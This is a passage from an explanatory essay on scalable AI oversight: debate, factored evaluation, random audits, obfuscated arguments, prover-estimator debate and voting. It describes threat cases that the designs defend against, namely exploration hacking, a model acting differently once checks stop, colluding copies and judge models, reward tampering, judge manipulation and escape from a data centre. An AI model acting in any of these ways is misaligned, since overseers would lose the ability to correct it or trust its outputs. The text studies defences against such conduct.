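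Chance also causes problems. If a player describes a simulated epidemic in which nobody catches the disease, each person's escape may be plausible even though the overall result is very improbable, so the rival has no single false step to point to. Irving and colleagues note that one could fix every chance event in advance, but they doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they leave the problem open.

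The theorem doesn't show that debate can solve more problems than amplification, because PSPACE also describes what a procedure can solve by calling itself to polynomial depth, as amplification does with sub-questions. But debate can need fewer steps. Suppose a person can compare any two holiday destinations and has a thousand to choose from. Comparing them in pairs takes a tree with ten levels. A debate needs only two statements, because one player names a destination and the other names a better one if it exists. The second player does the searching, which also helps when a person would struggle to think of the right sub-question. Irving and colleagues say that amplification could gain the same advantage if the part that asks sub-questions were trained to expose mistakes.

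### Commitment in the image experiment

Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows how much it can matter whether the liar has to commit to an answer. In the version described earlier, where the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures, the liar had to name a digit before anyone revealed a pixel. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

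| Pixels shown | Judge correct with random pixels | Honest player wins, no commitment | Honest player wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, debate without commitment improved on random pixels by 15 percentage points, and commitment added another 14.5. With four pixels, commitment accounted for 25.5 of the 37 points gained. Once the liar has claimed that a 5 is an 8, the honest player can use its few pixels against that claim alone instead of guarding against all nine wrong digits. The test also favored the liar, because the researchers tried all nine lies on each picture and counted whichever worked best.

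These figures are weak evidence of what training would produce. The players were search programs that could consult the judge as they planned, and they explored 10,000 possible continuations before each move to approximate perfect play. Irving and colleagues also assigned one player to be honest, so the experiment tested whether honesty would win, not whether a player trained only to win would learn to be honest.

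### When telling the truth wins a debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simpler game of this kind mathematically. Two players who know every fact about the world take turns revealing one fact at a time, N each. They can't lie. The judge updates their beliefs correctly on each fact but ignores that a player chose it. The player whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief earns more. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the true answer.

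The debate is guaranteed to be truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N facts, because either player can reveal all of them without help. This guarantee no longer holds once the answer depends on N + 1 facts. The error can then be as large as the scale allows in the worst case, and for some questions it averages half that.

Some questions are unfair to the honest player. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts work. All ten do, but the judge initially gives each part a 50% chance of working. With five turns, the honest player can show that five parts work, and the liar reveals nothing relevant. The judge then gives the machine a 1 in 32 chance of working.

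Other questions stay uncertain until the judge has seen the last fact. If the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, a judge who has seen nine of them still thinks the chances are even. A liar can also distract the judge with alarming facts. It might reveal that a bridge by the sea has ordinary steel bolts, so that the honest player must use a turn to show that the bolts have a protective coating. If the liar has enough such facts, the honest player runs out of turns.

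High-level claims and commitments could help with such questions, and Kovařík and Carey think both are probably critical to debate's success. A player who says the machine doesn't work might have to name the faulty part, which the judge would then test. For the switches, a player might have to say whether each half of the row contains an odd number, and the rival would dispute one half. A question tree helps in another way, by giving each judge a separate limit. One judge can check the first five parts of the machine and another the last five, as long as the experts who report to the judge at the top have no reason to lie.

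Designers can also test a debate without knowing the true answer, by checking whether the result changes when the speaking order is reversed. The last player to speak has an advantage in this game, because nobody can reply. If reversing the order under optimal play changes the judge's final belief from 0.3 to 0.7, at least one of those beliefs is wrong by 0.2 or more. In the image experiment with six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 67.4 per cent of the time when it moved first and 81.5 per cent when it moved second. With commitment, the figures were 87.4 and 90.4 per cent. Commitment, the rule that helped honesty most, therefore also reduced the effect of order from 14.1 percentage points to 3. A small effect of order doesn't prove that a debate favours the truth, though, since the judge in the example of the ten-part machine reaches the wrong conclusion whoever goes first.

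The order doesn't matter when each fact is independent evidence for one side, as is roughly true of a car's advantages and drawbacks. Both players then reveal their strongest evidence, and the judge can stop once the losing side can no longer catch up. The result can still be wrong if one side has more unrevealed evidence. An honest player with three strong facts and fifty weak ones may only draw with a liar who has only three strong facts. A similar problem arose in the questions about literary tone and the ages of the high-school activists, where the truth depended on many small remarks. Results improve when each further detail matters much less than the last, because the judge can be nearly right long before seeing everything.

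### How large a penalty random checks need

Random checks are another way to discourage lies. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a powerful overseer examines an agent's work in full only rarely and at random, but punishes deception severely. The FAQ compares this to auditing a company, where even someone who is 99 per cent sure of getting away with tax evasion won't try it if the punishment is terrible enough.

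To work out how severe the punishment must be, suppose a lie gains 1 when nobody checks it and costs a penalty P when somebody does. An honest answer earns 0. If judges check 1 per cent of answers, the expected reward for lying is:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P

This is negative only if P is more than 99. If judges check 10 per cent of answers, the penalty only has to exceed 9, and if they check half, it has to exceed 1.

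The calculation assumes that a check always gives the right result. Suppose the judge condemns 60 per cent of the lies they check and 40 per cent of the true answers, and that an expert keeps the gain from a lie that passes. With 1 per cent of answers checked, a lie earns 0.994 − 0.006P on average and a true answer earns −0.004P, so the penalty P must be more than 497 to make lying the worse choice. At that level, an honest expert loses about 2 per answer on average, so it would rather not answer at all. The designer could fix this by paying a flat fee of more than 2 for every answer. Because the fee is the same for lies and true answers, it doesn't change which earns more. But if the judge condemns true answers more often than lies, a larger penalty makes honesty less attractive.

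Rare penalties also work less well on a model in training than on a taxpayer, who knows about the punishment in advance. The model usually has to receive a penalty before it can learn from it. With 1 per cent of answers checked, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a hundred lies all escape, in which case training on them would reinforce lying. Very large penalties can also make learning unstable. If a designer caps them at 10 for this reason, judges must check more than one answer in eleven.

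Factored evaluation can use much smaller penalties if every unchecked answer earns the same flat amount, as in the earlier example of random checks. The large penalties are needed when an expert has something else to gain from lying, like the expert who gave the false price.

### Copies that help one another

Many of the experts are likely to be copies of one model, since Ought planned to take both answers to a question from the same language model. Such copies might cooperate, rather than each pursuing only its own reward as assumed so far.

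Two debaters competing on the same question can't both gain by cooperating, because a win for one is a loss for the other. In theory, this holds even over many debates, since the best strategy in a series of zero-sum games is to treat each one separately. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but concluded that this would probably make matters worse. The judge has no independent measure of honesty, so both debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that agree.

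Across a question tree, however, one copy can give up some reward so that another gains more. The expert on the clinic's price could accept a loss of 0.1 so that the expert who says surgery is cheaper gains 0.4. It would not do this if it cared only about its own reward. If every copy cared about the total for all copies, the reward would not influence them, because the total for each question is 1 whoever wins. True and false answers would be equally good, and the copies would be free to pursue any other goal they shared. Factored evaluation therefore needs experts who each care about their own reward in particular.

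A training procedure could also create this sort of cooperation by accident. If it adds up what one side earned across the whole tree and reinforces each of that side's answers according to the total, the false price gets credit for the win on surgery. To keep the rewards separate, the procedure must credit each answer only with what it earned on its own question.

Human judgement is expensive, so developers would probably train a model to imitate human judges and use it for most decisions. Buhl and colleagues warn that this model might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. They suggest using a judge model too weak to plan such a deception, which should be possible because imitating human judges doesn't require superhuman ability. Developers can also show the same debates to the model and to people, and check whether their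 decisions match.

Irving and colleagues propose using the similarity between copies by letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier steps. They think this would make an intentional lie very easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

### From a good incentive to good behaviour

A good incentive rewards honesty most, but training still has to produce a model that answers honestly. Buhl and colleagues set out four claims that a developer would have to defend before relying on a system trained through debate: training has brought the players close to the best available strategies, those strategies give mostly correct answers, the system will keep behaving similarly in use, and its remaining mistakes cannot cause unacceptable harm. The argument from good incentives mainly supports the second claim.

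Training may stop too early or cycle between strategies. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters could both learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One could then return to lying and win for a while. Training the debaters against earlier versions of each other sometimes prevents this.

A model could also hold back its training by never trying certain strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, sending the judge to the price list would earn a debater a high reward, but training can't reinforce that move if neither debater ever makes it. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for this by keeping one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, the opponent probably had few good strategies left to discover. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind,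 and they call this a major gap in their argument.

A model can also get a high reward while pursuing a goal other than accuracy. During training, a model whose goal is accuracy and one whose goal is to avoid correction may both report £4,000. They might behave differently once the second infers that the checks have stopped. Buhl and colleagues would therefore continue the debates and the training during use. This limits the damage only if little can go wrong before the next update. If each mistake costs at most £50 and the system makes 200 decisions between updates, the loss is at most £10,000. This approach does not protect against a single action with disastrous and irreversible results.

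Finally, an expert may be able to affect the world by means other than its answers. It might manipulate the judge or tamper with the software that records the reward. Irving and colleagues would keep debaters' statements short, because they think one short sentence is unlikely to take control of a person's judgement. Buhl and colleagues imagine a research agent that works for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a written report. Its operators then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues still count the agent's escape from the data centre among the three threats that a developer would have to address. The proof for factored evaluation compares only the rewards for different answers, so it doesn't cover an expert that can change the score and collect the full reward for any answer.

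## When nobody can find the false step

Premise 4 is that the experts can find the true answers to the sub-questions judges ask. This looks safe for a sub-question like what a clinic charges, because an expert can look up the price. But an expert can know the answer to a hard question without knowing the answers to the sub-questions a judge would use to check it. A mechanic may be sure from the sound of an engine that something in it is broken and still not know which part.

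In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can exploit this gap with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false claim in which neither side can find the false step. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one has no specific step to object to.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano found the problem in experiments where people who knew physics debated physics problems in front of judges who didn't. Barnes told Filan that debate is easier to test with people than a full question tree. A tree with 30 questions needs 30 participants, because nobody is supposed to know the whole context, whereas a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. The researchers recruited judges online and kept those who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

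Much of the work was finding tricks that let the dishonest side win and changing the rules to stop them. One trick was overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. If the judge picks the debater whose figure turns out closer, a debater who says 99.99 per cent beats one who says 98 per cent in 98 debates out of 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. On a logarithmic score, for example, the honest debater averages about −0.10 and the overconfident one about −0.18.

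Another trick was to make claims that were each true but misleading together. To counter it, the researchers added a question to each round about which answer that round's claims supported, so the honest debater could dispute the inference.

Researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which can be built with a general recipe. A debater who has to defend a false claim F picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Neither debater knows which claim is false, because neither knows whether A is true.

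The debater then supports each of the two claims in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims and exactly one is false. When the judge asks about any one of them, the honest debater can only say that it is almost certainly true. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying.

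### A factor that nobody can find

The paper's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can show that a number like this isn't prime without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Tests of this kind are quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody has published an efficient method for factoring numbers that large.

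Suppose a dishonest expert says that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the expert claims there is no factor in that range. The expert then splits the range in two, at a point where the factor seems equally likely to be on either side, and claims that neither part contains a factor. One of these two claims is false. The honest expert knows this from the quick test, but can't tell which claim is false without making progress towards factoring the number.

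The honest expert therefore has to guess. After ten splits, the chance of having chosen the part with the factor every time is 1 in 1,024, and about a thousand splits remain. If a single guess is wrong, the path ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the liar appears to have told the truth.

The experts who counted the primes up to 100 could count the primes in every range, so they didn't have to guess which half contained the mistake.

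Giving each range its own experts, as factored evaluation does, doesn't help. Suppose the judge at the top asks about 1,000 ranges, and the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. An expert who has to answer yes or no does best to say its range has no factor, which is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The judge receives 1,000 replies of "no factor", concludes that the number is prime and rewards the false answer. Each expert gave the most accurate answer it could and the judge combined the replies correctly, but one reply was false and no expert could have known which.

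A larger reward wouldn't change this. If an expert is rewarded for naming the half that contains the factor and has no idea which it is, either answer earns half the reward on average, whether the reward is 1 or a million. The expert therefore has no reason to prefer the true answer. Training may teach a model a new method, if it can learn one, but otherwise a reward can only affect which answer the expert chooses from those it can produce.

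The replies would be more useful if the experts could state probabilities. Each would give a 0.1 per cent chance that its range contains a factor, and a judge who added these chances up would expect one factor. That agrees with the quick test, even though nobody can say where the factor is.

### Why a general objection isn't enough

The honest expert could say that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest expert can say the same about a sound argument. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest expert has to prove that the quick test is reliable. The proof needs two claims, that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right when it reports a factor. The dishonest expert can reply that one of these claims must be wrong, without knowing which.

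Suppose each side gives an argument with 1,000 steps. The sound argument has no false steps, and the obfuscated argument has a single false step. A judge who checks ten random steps in each argument will find the false one only 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both arguments pass. Finding it half the time takes 500 checks. Liars can therefore win with obfuscated arguments if the judge accepts any argument in which nobody can point to a false step, and they can defeat sound arguments if the judge rejects any argument that someone says must contain an error.

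Checking every step would work if judges never made mistakes. But Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments already had around 30 questions when less than half of the tree was written out. On the smallest questions, the two sides' answers were furthest apart at roughly 100 and 96 per cent. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

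They don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. The honest expert could explain that mistakes in a short mathematical proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. A capable opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, while failure to find a factor is evidence of very little. But in other fields, a judge may not be able to follow such an explanation. In the discussion of the post, one reader proposed debating whether an argument looked obfuscated. The reply was that a physicist's suspicion may come from having solved many problems and sensing that one approach makes things messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

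Barnes told Filan that a related problem arises with knowledge learned from data. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all its training examples. To check that it did, somebody would have to go back through the examples, which isn't practical every time the rule comes up.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. As the discussion under *Debate update* explains, a person may break a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. The resulting tree can look just like a good one unless someone expands all of it.

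### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid this problem, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require the first debater to write out a complete argument in steps that a human could judge. The second debater points to one step and says it is wrong. A human judges only that step, and the verdict decides the debate.

An obfuscated argument fails here because the opponent can check every step. Trying to show in this way that RSA-2048 has no factors would require writing out more than 10^300 divisions.

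If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power by doing work proportional to at most T log T, which is only slightly more than producing the argument takes. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. Debate is called "doubly efficient" when both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts quickly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. The model might predict that 75 per cent of people would see a flaw in one study. If its opponent objects, a group of people judge the study, and the model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

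This version works well only if small changes in human judgement can't greatly change the final result. A constant K measures how sensitive the result is to those changes. The number of judgements is called constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with K². Even when K is 1, the published protocol has to detect an error of 1/600 in a stated probability, and its formula requires roughly 20 million judgements per dispute. The researchers' computer-checked proof uses different constants, but a practical system would probably need a much coarser test.

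The method's main drawback is that the honest debater must write out an argument humans can check, even if that takes a million steps. The method therefore doesn't cover questions that have no human-checkable argument of a practical length. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about a particular set of questions.

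### Testing whether the other side could know

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the paper, explains why dividing the argument into levels is still tempting. Suppose a model uses its own rules of thumb to solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 to justify to a human. The full argument has a million steps, but the debaters need only 2,000 if they write out the top level and then the justification for one disputed step.

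But this brings obfuscation back, because the top-level steps can be claims that neither debater knows how to check. The post considers letting the second debater challenge the first to show that it can answer questions of the relevant kind. In the factoring case, the second debater could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the first debater which ranges contain a factor of the product. The second debater knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy wrongly claims that there are no factors, the second debater has shown that its opponent makes claims it can't support.

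This works only if the test question looks just like the real one. In some problems, nobody can construct such a question together with its answer. In cryptography, for example, a function can scramble its input so thoroughly that it is hard to find even one input with the required kind of output. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could say it doesn't know. A respondent conceded that the scheme would need some way to show that the two questions are similarly difficult, and that nobody yet knew how to state this usefully.

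In the same discussion, Barnes suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in circumstances that people could learn to recognise. To build one, a liar has to spread the chance of an error over many small claims, which is easy with factors but may often be difficult with other subjects.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach, in which the second debater never has to find the false step. One debater, Alice, is the prover, who answers the question and breaks her argument into sub-claims. The other, Bob, is the estimator, who says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

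1. Alice answers the hard question, and Bob gives the probability that the main claim is true. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
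4. A fixed rule works out how likely the original claim would be if Bob's new probabilities were right. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with higher stakes.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

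To see how Bob deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice says a number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. Exactly one range contains a factor, but neither debater knows which. Bob says each range has a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low. For simplicity, suppose someone can now check that range. Alice gains 0.1 if it has no factor, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it has one, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

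Bob doesn't know where the factor is, but Alice can't exploit his ignorance because she doesn't know either. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, Bob's probabilities are *indistinguishable* to Alice from the truth, which means roughly that no test she could run would tell the two apart on average.

### What happens when Bob lies

The rules also have to protect an honest Alice. Suppose her main claim is true and rests on four true pieces of evidence, any three of which would be enough. The stakes are 1/4 for the initial reward, 1/2 for the check on Bob's consistency and 1 for the human verdict.

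If Bob truthfully gives the main claim a probability of 100 per cent, Alice earns only the initial 0.25. If he says 20 per cent, her initial reward averages 0.05, and she says that his figure is too low. Bob then has to give probabilities for the evidence. If he admits that all four pieces are true, the rule puts the main claim at 100 per cent, and Alice gains half of the 0.8 difference, which brings her average total to 0.45.

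Bob could try to keep his story consistent. For the main claim to have only a 20 per cent chance, there must be an 80 per cent chance that at least two pieces of evidence are false. Bob must therefore give at least one piece a probability of 60 per cent or less. Alice picks that piece and says his figure is too low, and the human confirms that the evidence is true. She gains at least 0.4, so her total is again at least 0.45. Either way, Bob would have done better to tell the truth and lose 0.25.

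The result changes if the main claim depends on ten pieces of evidence all being true. To justify his 20 per cent, Bob now needs just one false piece 80 per cent of the time. He can spread that 80 per cent evenly across the ten pieces, which gives each a 92 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one, the human confirms it, and she gains only 0.08. Her total is 0.13, so with these stakes Bob does better by lying.

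### Stable and unstable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if small errors about the sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. If the chance of error on each sub-claim is at most ε, then:

chance of error on the main claim ≤ ρ × ε

This must hold however the errors on the sub-claims depend on one another. The table shows the lowest probability Bob can give a true main claim if all its sub-claims are true and he gives each of them a 90 per cent chance.

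| The main claim is true if | ρ | Lowest probability for the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| any one of four sub-claims is true | 1 | 90% |
| any three of four are true | 2 | 80% |
| all four are true | 4 | 60% |
| all ten of ten are true | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, Bob supposes that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The main claim then has no chance of being true, although he is wrong by only 10 percentage points about each sub-claim.

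Bob honestly gave these same probabilities for the ten ranges of factors, where one sub-claim really was false. The rules can't distinguish a sound argument that needs all ten steps from an obfuscated one with a single false step, so with moderate stakes Alice loses by giving either. Barnes and Christiano had found this symmetry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject both arguments, because they consider it safer to reject a sound argument than to accept a flawed one.

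Many arguments based on evidence are more stable. Suppose 200 of 300 studies found that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies did. At least 50 of the favourable studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared. That is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. A proof with 200 necessary steps has a ρ of 200.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in July 2026. In an earlier version, the definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim, as in the table.

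### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can win. For a tree with d levels of splitting, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is, provided that her argument is ρ-stable and she knows the true answer to every sub-claim in it.

*Soundness* means that a dishonest prover can't do as well. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward to no more than this:

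(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The term η is a small allowance that Bob can reduce by doing more work. In a tree with one level of splitting and ρ = 2, Alice can earn 0.25 if she is always right. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, Bob can limit her to 0.15 plus η. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable, or either debater to know where the errors are.

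Premise 4 is one of the conditions of the completeness half, because Alice has to know the answers to her sub-claims. Prover-estimator debate therefore doesn't ensure that an honest answer wins the reward when the experts can't answer the smaller questions, but it does change the result for a liar. A false answer won the reward in the yes-or-no version of the factoring example. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can gain no more from an obfuscated argument than chance and η allow.

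With a ρ of 4 and five levels, an honest Alice can earn as little as 1/4,096, and training takes on the order of 4^5, or about a thousand, debates to get a useful signal. If every sub-claim is necessary, ρ equals the number of sub-claims in each split. The number of debates needed then grows as fast as the full tree, so the method loses its advantage over checking everything.

Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. With q sub-claims in each split, the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. Alice would therefore have to arrange the 300 drug studies in many small groups. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's work as "comparable effort", which is accurate only when the splits are small.

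The proof also doesn't give a practical way to train Bob. It shows that a good strategy for him exists by describing a procedure that would construct it, but each step needs the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure on a question that is too hard to check. In practice, Bob would have to learn his strategy by playing against Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

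### The dispute over how much this solves

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Barnes was one of the first to comment. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

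Jacob Pfau asked why. He thought most people who knew the problem would consider it a significant advance to learn that only completeness was at risk. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. A judge can easily avoid rewarding false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is rewarding the honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*.

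The disagreement is less about the mathematics than about what would count as a solution. Soundness helps if the goal is to make sure that training doesn't reward lies, because the protocol deals with obfuscated arguments without anyone having to recognise them. But a method that discards many honest arguments isn't enough for finding out what an expert knows. Factored evaluation needs to do this because its purpose is to give the better answer more reward.

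Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice, perhaps because honest experts can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol for determining whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one.

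In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. They pointed out that somebody would have to know that the pieces of evidence were independent, and asked whether a human judge could tell. The corrected 2026 paper doesn't include the proof.

Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes said that the original definition seemed to rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such a proof, but with a ρ so high that the honest prover's reward is close to zero. The corrected paper suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

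Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same knowledge and rules of thumb, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Factored evaluation has a similar problem if the experts who defend false answers know more than their rivals.

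Charlie Steiner raised the problem of systematic human error. Suppose people rate any cheerful-sounding claim as probable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which one the human will see, so she can steer the debate towards a claim that people will misjudge. If Bob gives the true probability, he loses when the human disagrees, but if he predicts the human's mistake, his probabilities may be inconsistent with the ones he gave earlier. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but that a strong enough bias would make the result unsafe even if someone could check the whole tree.

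Pfau proposed a way to measure how often experts can find stable arguments. The debaters would read a textbook proof that the judge couldn't see, and argue over whether it used a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's author would probably have chosen one method over the other. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence in that case.

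Irving wanted more experiments with people too. He thought most studies since 2020 had been too small or too weakly designed to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes preferred experiments with well-trained judges who spend a long time on each question. She argued that a method should get the right answer very reliably, and that beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin is too low a standard.

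## How errors build up from step to step

Premise 5 is that when the other premises hold imperfectly, the remaining failures don't build up enough to make any judge favor a worse answer. In a tree with many levels, even a small failure rate at each question can have a large effect.

### A tree of 121 questions

Suppose every question in a tree has three sub-questions, and the smallest questions are four levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. If each step fails independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^121, or about 30 per cent. If any failure spoils the final answer, that answer will be spoiled about 70 per cent of the time, which makes the method too unreliable to use.

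If three people answer each question and the majority wins, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. Voting triples the work but cuts the chance of a failure anywhere in the tree to about 3.5 per cent, which is why Ought began using it.

The improvement depends on the three people making mistakes independently. If one mistake in ten is one that everybody makes, the chance of a failure somewhere in the tree is about 14 per cent, and adding more voters can't bring it below 11 per cent.

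### A million steps without an error

When errors are nearly independent, voting on each step can keep a very long chain of steps correct. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small OpenAI model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the model received the current position and a strategy, and the researchers sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. The model completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

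If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 0.99, a lead of three gets every move right about 34 per cent of the time, and a lead of four about 99 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But p must be above 1/2 on every step, because where it is lower, a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

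When the model went through the same 10,000 moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. But its errors were not completely independent. In the full run, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from a model that had become confused. Without this filter, the first two votes would both have been wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

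The puzzle suited voting because it came with a strategy and its correct answers matched each other exactly. Two good answers to an open-ended question may share almost no words.

### Three agents and a vote

In 2016, Christiano considered how voting could work when there is no single correct answer. The problem, which he called *reliability amplification*, is how to build a more reliable agent out of copies of one that usually behaves well but has a small probability ε of behaving like an adversary.

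His proposal uses three copies. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposed action it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes.

The chance that two or more copies are bad is about 3ε². The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time. That gives a failure rate of about ε, the same as using one agent. Any improvement therefore depends on the good agents recognising good proposals. If they always can, the group fails only when two or more copies are bad, and a failure rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent.

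Good agents may also fail to agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. Three agents will usually give three different answers. If they can't tell that the others' answers are good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. The difficulty grows when agents make a series of decisions. If the group adopts one agent's opening move and that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue, so the group needs a shared plan.

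The agents' abilities must also be roughly balanced. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two may persuade them even though they outnumber it. If it can't get its own proposal adopted, it can still vote for whichever of their proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

Breaking questions down makes errors more likely, while voting makes them less likely. Suppose each new answer relies on ten earlier ones, and a failure in any of them spoils it. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent rises to about 1 per cent, and a perfect majority vote among three such answers then lowers it to 0.03 per cent. But a starting rate of 1 per cent rises to nearly 10 per cent, and the vote lowers it only to 2.6 per cent. After another round of breaking down and voting, it is 13 per cent. In this example, errors shrink from one round to the next only if the starting rate is below about a third of 1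 per cent.

Voting also takes time the agents could have spent on the problem. The scheme therefore works only if breaking questions down adds more ability than voting removes, for the same change in reliability. Christiano thought this was plausible but not certain.

### Why rewards tolerate careless judges

Christiano thought reliability amplification was necessary for agents trained by imitation, because reliability would otherwise fall with every round. Pure reinforcement learning already has some protection, he noted, because an overseer who fails 1 per cent of the time changes the reward by only 0.01.

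For example, suppose a true answer earns 0.6 on average and a false one earns 0.4. If the overseer fails in the worst possible way in 1 per cent of cases, giving the true answer 0 and the false one 1, the averages become 0.594 and 0.406. The true answer still earns more, so the agent still has an incentive to give it. An agent trained by imitation would have learned the errors in that 1 per cent too.

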